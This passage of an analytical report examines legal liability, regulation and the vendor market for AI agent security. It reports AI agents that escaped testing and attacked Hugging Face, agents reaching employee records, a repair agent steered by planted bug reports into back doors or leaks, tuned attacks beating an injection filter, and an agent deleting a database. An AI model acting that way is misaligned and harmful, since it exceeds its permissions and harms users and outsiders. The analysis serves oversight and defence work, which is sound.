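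Public nuisance means an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as the right to clean water. Courts disagree about how far it extends. In 2017, a California appeal court used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioids. A judge may accept that attacks on shared internet services harm everyone, or treat the case as a private dispute between two companies.

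*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and pay $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Eighty violations would cost $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each misled user as a violation, a million such users would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion.

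According to the complaint, agents in some incidents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. An organisation whose records an agent took would have its usual duties under data-protection law to report the breach. It is less clear whether the developer becomes legally responsible for handling data that none of its staff decided to collect.

### The European Commission's powers

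The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as the model behind the repair agent. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce risks to society, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model for testing, and fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. In extreme cases, it may restrict the model's availability in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

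The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how these had affected the EU and what changes each company had made since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

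Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said, more cautiously, that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. A request for information or an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law.

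The Commission's main legal problem is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, argues that the incidents happened during testing and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaping agent has been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who says the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

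Scannell has the better reading of the exemption for models that were never on sale, because the exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market, not on how its test affects others. But some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used GPT-5.6 Sol, which seems to have been public by then. If that model was already available in the EU, OpenAI already had a duty to assess and reduce the model's risks, and would find it harder to rely on the exemption for tests of it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned researchers that the exceptions do not cover everything they do. A court may also have to decide whether the Commission can fine a company for events in July, before its powers took effect.

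These powers do not apply to the repair agent's owner, which only rents a model. The Act has no separate rules for agents, and the European Commission has described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". A company that uses an agent to screen job applicants or assess people's credit will face the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed most of those rules to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

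### Two European laws for software makers

The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive are more likely to affect an ordinary software company, because both cover the product that the repair agent edits.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Makes manufacturers build and maintain secure products | Lets injured people claim compensation for defective products |
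| Dates | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Software that customers install | Covered | Covered |
| Software that runs only in the cloud | Mostly outside, unless an installed product or device needs it to work | Covered |
| Who enforces it | National authorities, with fines | Injured people, through the courts |

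If criminals exploit a back door that the repair agent added to a program shops install, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the company to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The company has the same duty whether a person or an agent wrote the code. If the product runs only on the company's own servers, the Act probably does not apply, though other EU rules on network security might.

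If the back door lets an attacker wipe a shopper's personal files, the shopper may have a claim under the directive. The company cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, because under the directive a manufacturer stays fully liable when a defect and an outsider's act together cause the damage. Each EU country must write the directive into its own law, so the details of a claim may differ between countries.

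### The FTC and general law in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, relies on its long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In the autumn of 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Axios. Later that month, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives.

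The FTC can act against a company whether or not it built a frontier model. If the repair agent's owner tells customers that nobody outside the company can obtain their data, and then lets strangers' bug reports steer an agent with access to it, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. Unfairness is harder to prove because the agency must show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A leak of shoppers' records is more likely to meet this test than a break-in that caused customers no clear loss.

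States can act as well. A group of 15 states is seeking answers from OpenAI about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's rule against blaming the AI covers anyone who "used" it, so it applies to the repair agent's owner as well as to OpenAI.

### The bills in Congress

Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. The proposals on dangerous models mostly do not apply to ordinary companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, which would require audits and incident reports from a handful of developers and replace differing state laws with uniform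 rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers a revised version of the act, which would leave stronger state laws in place, along with the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main power or duty | Effect on the repair agent's owner |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations of frontier models, but no binding federal safety standards | None directly |
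| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | New models may arrive later |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Someone its agent harms might be able to sue the model's developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a large developer to slow, suspend or shut down a model | The agent could stop working without notice |

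The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act named the attack on Hugging Face as an example of the danger when they introduced the bill on 23 July. Yet *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report an event only if it occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which probably explains the wording.

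None of these proposals is law, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, so the next versions may be stricter. Unless Congress changes its approach, a company's legal responsibility for an ordinary agent will still come mainly from contracts, state law and the FTC's general powers.

### Who should pay?

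The best argument for making developers liable is that they can often prevent harm most cheaply. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed assigning liability for accidents in general on this basis. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million training a model to stop at a system's boundary, while each of its 10,000 customers would have to spend $2,000 on a separate safeguard. The customers would spend $20 million in total for the same protection, and they cannot inspect or retrain the model. The argument for developer liability is strongest when the developer also runs the agent, as OpenAI did in July.

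The main objection is that a developer does not choose the permissions its customers give their agents. It cannot take the pipeline token away from the repair agent, and might not know that the agent has one. If it had to pay for every customer's mistakes, it would either restrict the model for everyone or raise its prices, so careful customers would subsidise careless ones. The developer of a downloadable model would have even less control.

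Deployers, the companies that put agents to work, choose the task, the data and the permissions. They also receive the benefit, much as an employer does. An employer usually has to pay for harm its staff do in the course of their work, even if it supervised them properly. Deployer liability would give the repair agent's owner a reason to remove the pipeline token today. But a deployer may take every reasonable precaution and still suffer from a flaw that only the developer could find. A small company may also be unable to pay. If an agent working for a firm with $100,000 in assets does $2 million of damage, the victim may recover only 5% of it, unless the firm is insured.

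Contracts let the parties allocate liability themselves, and they know more about their system than a legislature does. A bank can pay extra for a higher liability cap, while a hobbyist can accept a cheap service without one. Contracts can also change as quickly as the technology. But the shoppers and Hugging Face never signed a contract, and a contract between two companies cannot take away a third party's right to sue. Small customers rarely negotiate, so the terms often reflect the provider's bargaining power more than its ability to prevent harm.

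Injured outsiders should probably be able to claim from any company whose failure contributed to the harm, leaving those companies to divide the cost by contract. The EU directive already works roughly this way for defective products. When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. This protects the shopper when the software company is bankrupt, though a rich model developer could then pay most of the compensation for a fault that was mainly its customer's.

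## The market for agent security

A company that may have to pay for harm its agent causes has a reason to buy protection, and many firms now sell it. Demand is what buyers pay for, which can differ widely from what they need, what worries them and what sellers forecast. The repair agent's owner needs to remove the pipeline token, but this creates no demand because the owner can do it for free. Its security manager may tell a survey that agents are a grave concern and still have no budget for them. Forecasts are even further from demand. *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks is buying a business that had reached $100 million and expects it to bring in over $1 billion a year by fiscal 2029.

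### What is on sale

Cloud providers sell protection alongside their agent platforms. Large security firms, such as Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Okta, have extended their existing products for laptops, networks and staff logins to cover agents. AI laboratories build safeguards into their own services, and OpenAI has bought a testing company. Most start-ups concentrate on a single function.

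| Function | What the product does | Use for the repair agent | Some sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Finds agents and MCP servers, and what each can reach | Reveal that the agent can start the pipeline | Wiz, Snyk |
| Identity | Issues and limits credentials | Give each session its own account | Okta, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks |
| Input filtering | Screens text before the model reads it | Flag a planted bug report | Google, Check Point |
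| Runtime policy | Checks actions as the agent takes them | Refuse a request to an unlisted address | Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike |
| Testing | Attacks the agent before attackers do | Try hundreds of planted reports | OpenAI (Promptfoo), Gray Swan, Irregular |
| Monitoring | Records activity and raises alarms | Report an unexpected pipeline run | CrowdStrike, Wiz |

Most products combine several functions. According to its sales page, Wiz offers an inventory that needs no software on the customer's machines, an optional sensor that watches programs as they run, and a map of "attack paths". For the repair agent, such a path would lead from the public bug tracker through the agent and the pipeline to the live product. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian includes an "AI Kill Switch", according to 中财网's *CRWD云安全ARR破10亿 AI升级驱动增长新周期* (2026).

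### Sales so far

Two large firms have each disclosed annual recurring revenue for one of these products, meaning the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said in November 2026 that its AI security product, Prisma AIRS, had more than 1,000 customers and nearly $170 million in recurring revenue five quarters after its launch. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said the same month that Falcon Guardian had passed $100 million in recurring revenue in its first year, as 24/7 Wall St. reports.

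These are large sums for products that barely existed two years ago, and they show that some buyers do pay, but they are still a small part of each company's business. secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026) puts recurring revenue from all of Palo Alto Networks' newer security products at $9.73 billion, of which Prisma AIRS accounts for about 1.7%. Falcon Guardian makes up about 1.6% of the $6.26 billion reported in secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). Neither product is only for cloud-hosted agents, and a company that sells products in bundles has some freedom in how much of the price it credits to each.

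Identity products earn much more, but their sellers' revenue figures combine protection for agents with protection for staff and ordinary software. Idira, the identity business that Palo Alto Networks built on its purchase of CyberArk, had revenue of $1.26 billion in the last fiscal year, up 21%, according to 金融界's *Palo Alto(PANW.US)Q4电话会* (2026). Arora credits agents with boosting the business, but growth in the latest quarter was 23%, only slightly above the full-year rate, so agents have probably not transformed it yet. Okta's revenue for the quarter to 31 October rose 12% to $834 million, according to 金融界's *Okta(OKTA.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The number of its AI customers doubled during the quarter, but the significance of that is hard to judge without the starting number. Alspach's *Okta Sees 'Breakout Quarter' With Partners Amid Agentic Identity Push* (2026) reports that the consultants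 and resellers who install Okta's products are seeing surging demand for help with agents.

Reports of an "AI security" boom often mix agent security with other things. The same article on Palo Alto Networks counts all of the company's "next-generation security" revenue, then $9.1 billion, as AI security. That is more than 50 times what Prisma AIRS earned in November. AI also increases sales of security products that have little to do with protecting agents. Arora said companies are disclosing critical software flaws at nearly seven times last year's monthly average, after the release of models that are good at finding them. This raises demand for a service that blocks attacks on a flaw until the customer can install the fix.

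Start-ups rarely publish their sales, so outsiders usually see only their funding. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, raised $100 million in July 2025. Irregular, which later provided the environment for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, announced $80 million in funding that September. These sums reflect investors' expectations, and a start-up can raise a lot before it has many customers.

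### The acquisitions of 2025 and 2026

| Buyer and target | Price | Status | Target's main function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Wiz | $32 billion in cash | Announced March 2025, closed March 2026 | Finding risks across a company's cloud systems |
| Palo Alto Networks, CyberArk | $25 billion | Announced July 2025, closed February 2026 | Protecting powerful accounts |
| Check Point, Lakera | Undisclosed; about $300 million in press reports | Announced September 2025, since closed | Filtering prompts |
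| OpenAI, Promptfoo | Undisclosed | Announced March 2026 | Testing AI applications |
| Palo Alto Networks, Applied Compute | $4.5 billion in shares | Announced November 2026 | Training and running downloadable models |
| CrowdStrike, Zscaler | About $43.9 billion in shares | Announced November 2026, needs regulators' approval | Controlling network traffic |

The three largest deals total about $101 billion, but that is a poor measure of spending on agent security. CyberArk was founded in 1999 and Zscaler in 2007, and most of their customers bought protection for people and ordinary programs. Wiz reportedly passed $1 billion in recurring revenue in 2025 (Çıtak, 2026, *Google completes its largest-ever acquisition with $32 billion Wiz deal*), mainly from general cloud security. Lakera, an AI specialist, cost about 1% as much as Wiz if the press reports are right.

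The deals show what security the buyers think agents will need. The buyers paid most for tools that control accounts, networks and cloud settings, which agents share with every other program, and far less for filters that try to recognise malicious prompts. That ranking agrees fairly well with the experimental evidence, though the buyers also wanted the acquired companies' existing customers.

### What the surveys measure

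Sellers often cite surveys to support their case. One of the most repeated figures comes from Google Cloud's *State of infrastructure in the agentic AI era* (2026), where 79% of technology leaders name "security, governance, and operations" among their top challenges.

Google Cloud and a research firm surveyed 1,402 people at manager level or above in organisations with at least 1,000 staff, or 500 in Asia Pacific and Latin America. All of them considered AI important to their organisation and either ran generative AI or planned to within a year. The sample therefore excludes small firms and any large firm that had rejected AI as unsafe.

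The question did not mention agents. It asked about "scaling generative AI inference", which means running models for more users or more tasks. The 79% combines three subjects, and fewer than half of respondents picked security. A manager who worried only about keeping models up to date would count towards the 79%. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud flags AI agents' security & governance risks*, then reported that 79% see these subjects as their "biggest challenge", although respondents could pick several challenges.

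In a question about agents, 43% of respondents named the difficulty of connecting agents to older systems as one of their biggest infrastructure gaps, 36% named a lack of suitable databases, and 35% named insufficient security for access to several systems. Elsewhere the report describes the security gap as "preventing agentic deployment" for that 35%, although respondents were not asked whether it did. The survey's closest measure of demand is that 55% expected security to be among their largest investments in AI infrastructure over the next 12 to 24 months. More respondents named data and core infrastructure. The report ends by recommending Google's own security products, including Wiz.

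Wiz's best-known figure, from its *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), is that at least 57% of organisations have deployed self-hosted agent technologies. Wiz scanned hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025 and counted those with at least one such technology. This is better evidence than an opinion poll because it doesn't rely on people reporting their own use accurately. But the scan only detects software, so an abandoned experiment may count as much as an agent that runs a company's deployments. Wiz calls its adoption figures lower bounds for the environments it saw and warns against reading them as global adoption.

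Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) reports that about one in five of more than 500 early adopters of its scanning tool was deploying agent frameworks or MCP servers in production. Wiz found MCP servers alone in 80% of environments. The difference probably comes from what each company counted, since Snyk examined code and looked for use in production. Neither figure measures how many companies have an agent that can change a live system, as the repair agent can.

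Careful figures also lose their qualifications as they travel:

- Wiz's web page for its report puts the share of organisations running self-hosted models at 90%. In the report, 90% run self-hosted AI software of some kind and 63% run models.
- Wiz found an MCP server reachable from the internet in 5% of the environments that had any, which is about 4% of the total. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported it as 5% of all environments.
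- Wiz's sales page uses the 57% to argue that companies need an inventory of their agents. NHI Mgmt Group relays an analysis by EnforceAuth, another vendor, which takes figures from the same report to show that visibility is no longer the real gap and that companies need authorisation at runtime.

Surveys that ask whether people are concerned are even weaker evidence, because respondents can say yes without having to act on it. Darktrace, which sells defensive AI, reports in *THE State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that 92% of respondents are concerned about the security of AI agents at work and 96% say that defensive AI significantly improves their security. The 92% figure also appears in the headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), where a reader could easily mistake it for the industry association's own finding. Some samples are also small: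 Wiz's *AI Security Readiness* surveyed 100 people, a quarter of whom did not know which AI services their organisation ran. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 33%.

Google profits from both of the most quoted figures. It closed its purchase of Wiz on 11 March 2026, and Wiz published its report in April. The figures may still be accurate, but a journalist who cites both is not citing two independent sources.

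### Losses that fall on outsiders

The case for leaving agent security to the market assumes that insecure agents cost their buyers money, that buyers can recognise the products that work, and that sellers respond by supplying them. If all three are true, good protection should spread without much help from governments.

Buyers bear only some of the losses from agent failures. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, Lemkin had good reason to want a better safeguard. But when a planted report leads the repair agent to leak shoppers' records, much of the harm falls on the shoppers. Suppose such leaks cause an expected loss of $100,000 a year, of which the company bears $30,000 through legal claims and lost business. A product that prevented them for $50,000 a year would save $50,000 overall, but the company would lose $20,000 by buying it.

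The security engineer Ross Anderson made this argument about computer security in general in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless it could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. A growing market for agent security therefore doesn't prove that agents are getting safer.

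The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits Anderson's account. The first victim was an outsider, but OpenAI has since faced lawsuits and paused its most advanced training, and it now spends heavily on monitoring. Publicity can make the responsible company bear some of the cost. Publicity works best when the victim notices the attack and can trace it, but two of Anthropic's victims did not notice they had been attacked.

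### Can buyers recognise a good product?

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, but injection filters have the same problem. Suppose a good filter costs $60,000 a year to supply and is worth $80,000 to a customer, while a bad one costs $10,000 and is worth $20,000. If half the filters are good and customers can't tell which, a customer will pay at most the average value, $50,000. That doesn't cover the cost of a good filter, so sellers of good filters leave the market. Customers then learn to expect bad filters and pay no more than $20,000, although both sides would have gained from the sale of a good one.

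Buyers learn little from experience because attacks are rare. A company with a 5% chance of being attacked in a given year has a 95% chance of seeing no attack, so it may well renew its subscription to a useless filter. Google Cloud's report quotes a risk officer at the data company Dun & Bradstreet, who praises Google's Model Armor filter for its "robust protection against prompt injections". Nasr and colleagues' tuned attacks defeated Model Armor more than 90% of the time. The risk officer may be right about crude attacks, which are probably the only ones most customers see.

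Akerlof's problem is less serious for other products. The repair agent's owner can check an identity product in an afternoon by trying to open a forbidden repository with the agent's token. A network allowlist is just as easy to test. An inventory is harder to test because nobody knows how many agents it has missed, but the company can plant a few and see whether the product finds them. Buyers have the most trouble judging filters and detectors, whose failures depend on how clever the attacker is.

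Sellers respond to demand, as the first-year sales of Falcon Guardian show, but they respond to what buyers notice. Anderson pointed out that being first matters a great deal in software because customers find it costly to switch, so firms tend to release a product early and fix its security later. A seller of agent security has the same incentive, and gains more from a dashboard that looks good in a demonstration than from a filter that withstands a patient attacker six months after the sale.

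### Tests, certificates and purchasing rules

Independent testing is the most direct remedy, but somebody has to pay for it. If a thorough comparison of filters cost $200,000 and saved each of 100 buyers $10,000, the buyers would save $1 million in total, but no single buyer would save enough to justify commissioning the test. Some software contracts also forbid customers from publishing test results, a practice that database companies began in the 1980s. Governments and model developers have backed public contests to attack models, including Gray Swan's. Regular contests to attack the products marketed as protecting those models would help buyers more than another survey.

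Certificates can make a lemons market worse if they are easy to get. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, apparently because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. Anderson warned that a seller who chooses and pays the evaluator will look for a lenient one. A certificate is more useful if the buyer or a regulator chooses the evaluator.

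Large buyers can also write tests into their purchasing rules. A bank can demand a trial in which its own staff attack the product, or a warranty under which the seller pays if the product fails. Akerlof saw guarantees as a natural answer to uncertain quality, because a seller of bad goods can't afford to honour them. Small companies lack this bargaining power, though they benefit if the seller improves the product for everyone. Purchasing rules that only add questions to a form do little good, because a skilled sales team can answer them as well for a weak product as for a strong one.

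### Insurance

An insurer loses money when its customers' precautions fail, so it has a reason to find out which ones work. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped pay for the laboratory that became UL, which still tests electrical goods. An insurer could likewise charge the repair agent's owner less once the agent no longer has its pipeline token.

Agents are harder to insure than buildings. Insurers have little history of claims to work from, and the models keep changing. Many customers also use the same model, so one attack text may work against all of them. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a loss. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 10 claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If every loss comes from the same flaw, it may see no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average is the same, but in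 the second case the insurer needs far more money in reserve, and it learns almost nothing from the years without claims about which precautions help.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related claims. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude general liability claims arising from generative AI by adding standard wording from Verisk, which drafts common policy forms. The wording is optional, so two companies with similar policies may have different cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. General liability policies seldom cover stolen data, so excluding AI from them matters most when an agent defames somebody or causes physical damage.

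Cyber insurance fits the repair agent's risks more closely, but much of it applies only if someone has gained unauthorised access. A stolen repository token would probably qualify. A planted report is more doubtful, because the agent uses its own valid permissions. If the agent deletes a database with no attacker involved, the loss may be covered only if the policy includes system failures. Some insurers have clarified their wording. Coalition, for example, introduced a policy addition in 2024 that expressly includes security failures caused by AI.

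Some insurers also sell specialised cover. Armilla began selling insurance for AI failures through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. AIUC, a start-up, combines cover for agents with its own standard, AIUC-1, and repeated tests. This could provide a better certificate than one from a laboratory paid by the seller, provided that whoever sets the pass mark also bears a real share of the claims. Even good insurance does not fully correct for harm to outsiders, because an insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If the people harmed have no claim against the company, neither the company nor its insurer has a financial reason to protect them.

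### Problems with and without a buyer

Vendors can charge a yearly subscription for software that lists, filters or monitors, but it is much harder to charge for removing something. No vendor earns a subscription when the repair agent's owner removes the pipeline token, splits the work between two sessions or decides that a job doesn't need an agent. Yet removing secrets worked better than filtering text in Goel's experiment. Financial incentives therefore tend to favour adding products, even when simplifying the system works better.

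Some security work has no obvious buyer. Everyone who used Trivy or LiteLLM depended on the security of free software that few of them had paid for. A reliable count of agent incidents by cause would help every company choose its defences, but companies have little incentive to contribute their own failures, because doing so mostly embarrasses them. Vendors also sell little to the potential victims of other companies' agents beyond the ordinary protection they already have.

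Arora's reasons for buying Applied Compute show how business strategy can shape the choice of defence. Arora thinks the year's incidents showed how hard it is to predict what an agent will do, so the future of AI security depends on using a second model to supervise the first. He argues that supervising an application properly requires knowing how it is meant to behave, and that the team that trained it knows this best. On this reasoning, Palo Alto Networks must train models in order to supervise them.

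The first step is plausible for subtle misbehaviour, such as a well-disguised back door. But a network rule that blocks unlisted addresses and a token that can't start the pipeline both work without any knowledge of how the model was trained. A team that trains both models may also give them the same blind spots. Arora told analysts that the new business could become bigger than everything the company does today, so Palo Alto Networks has a strong financial reason to prefer the defence that requires that business.

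Commercial interests also affect how companies understand official advice. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* presents the research firm's own framework of 39 controls as the way to meet the six agencies' guidance, and invites clients to book a session about it. A busy security team may well find the list useful. But Forrester says the agencies issued the guidance because existing security frameworks are insufficient, whereas the agencies mainly advise organisations to deal with agents within those frameworks. A company that read only Forrester's version would be more likely to think it needed a new framework.

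Vendors also help write standards. Google and Microsoft both sell identity products and belong to the Coalition for Secure AI, which has made its own proposals on agent identity. Vendors know better than most regulators what large systems can do, so excluding them would probably produce worse standards. The evidence a vendor presents deserves more weight than its choice of which problem to address.

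Much of the public knowledge about agent security comes from security companies. BeyondTrust and Unit 42 each found the flaw in Amazon's Code Interpreter, and Koi exposed the malicious skills on ClawHub. Wiz found a critical flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models, and worked with the app-building service Lovable to stop its AI from repeating insecure patterns in customers' applications. Several vendors also give away tools that small companies could not afford to build.

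AWS gave BeyondTrust's researcher a $100 gift card, so the publicity was presumably worth far more to BeyondTrust than the reward. Research funded for publicity favours dramatic flaws in famous products over dull questions, such as how often a filter blocks honest bug reports. But companies sometimes publish against their own interest. Google researchers were among those who showed that tuned attacks defeat Google's Model Armor.

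### When the platform's owner sells the protection

Google now sells a platform for agents along with two security products: the Model Armor filter and, through Wiz, a service that looks for weaknesses in customers' cloud systems. A platform provider has advantages in selling security because it can see parts of the system that an outside vendor can't, and it can correct an unsafe setting for all its customers at once. AWS made such a correction when it changed newly deployed agents so that their role credentials were harder to steal.

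A cloud provider earns less from add-on security products if its free defaults are good. A default role with fewer permissions in AWS's starter kit would protect customers who buy no add-ons, but would also leave a scanning product with fewer problems to find. There is no evidence that any provider has kept a default unsafe to sell the fix. Customers can still ask which protections come with the platform and which cost extra.

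Wiz also has to assess the security of clouds that compete with its owner's. When Google (2025) announced the deal, it said one aim was to help customers use several clouds, and CRN's *Google Closes $32B Wiz Acquisition* reports that Wiz will continue to support customers of AWS and Microsoft. Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), from the law firm that advised Google, notes that the United States and the European Commission cleared the purchase unconditionally, so the promise to serve rival clouds depends on Google's commercial interest. That interest is strong for now because many of Wiz's customers use more than one cloud. Wiz might also become slower to publish flaws in Google's systems than in those of its rivals, which would be harder to notice.

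Independent vendors depend on the same platforms. *AI agent security moves deeper into runtime* (Wilson, 2026) describes how Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS inspects agents' activity inside Google Cloud. The company therefore competes with Wiz while relying on Wiz's owner, Google, for access. The article draws on an interview that the company's product manager gave as part of a Google Cloud series. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a similar question about independence, because developers use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors.

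A customer can keep most of the convenience of buying security from its cloud provider and still have it tested independently. The repair agent's owner could reasonably buy filtering and monitoring from its provider, as long as it hires someone else to test those defences with attacks.
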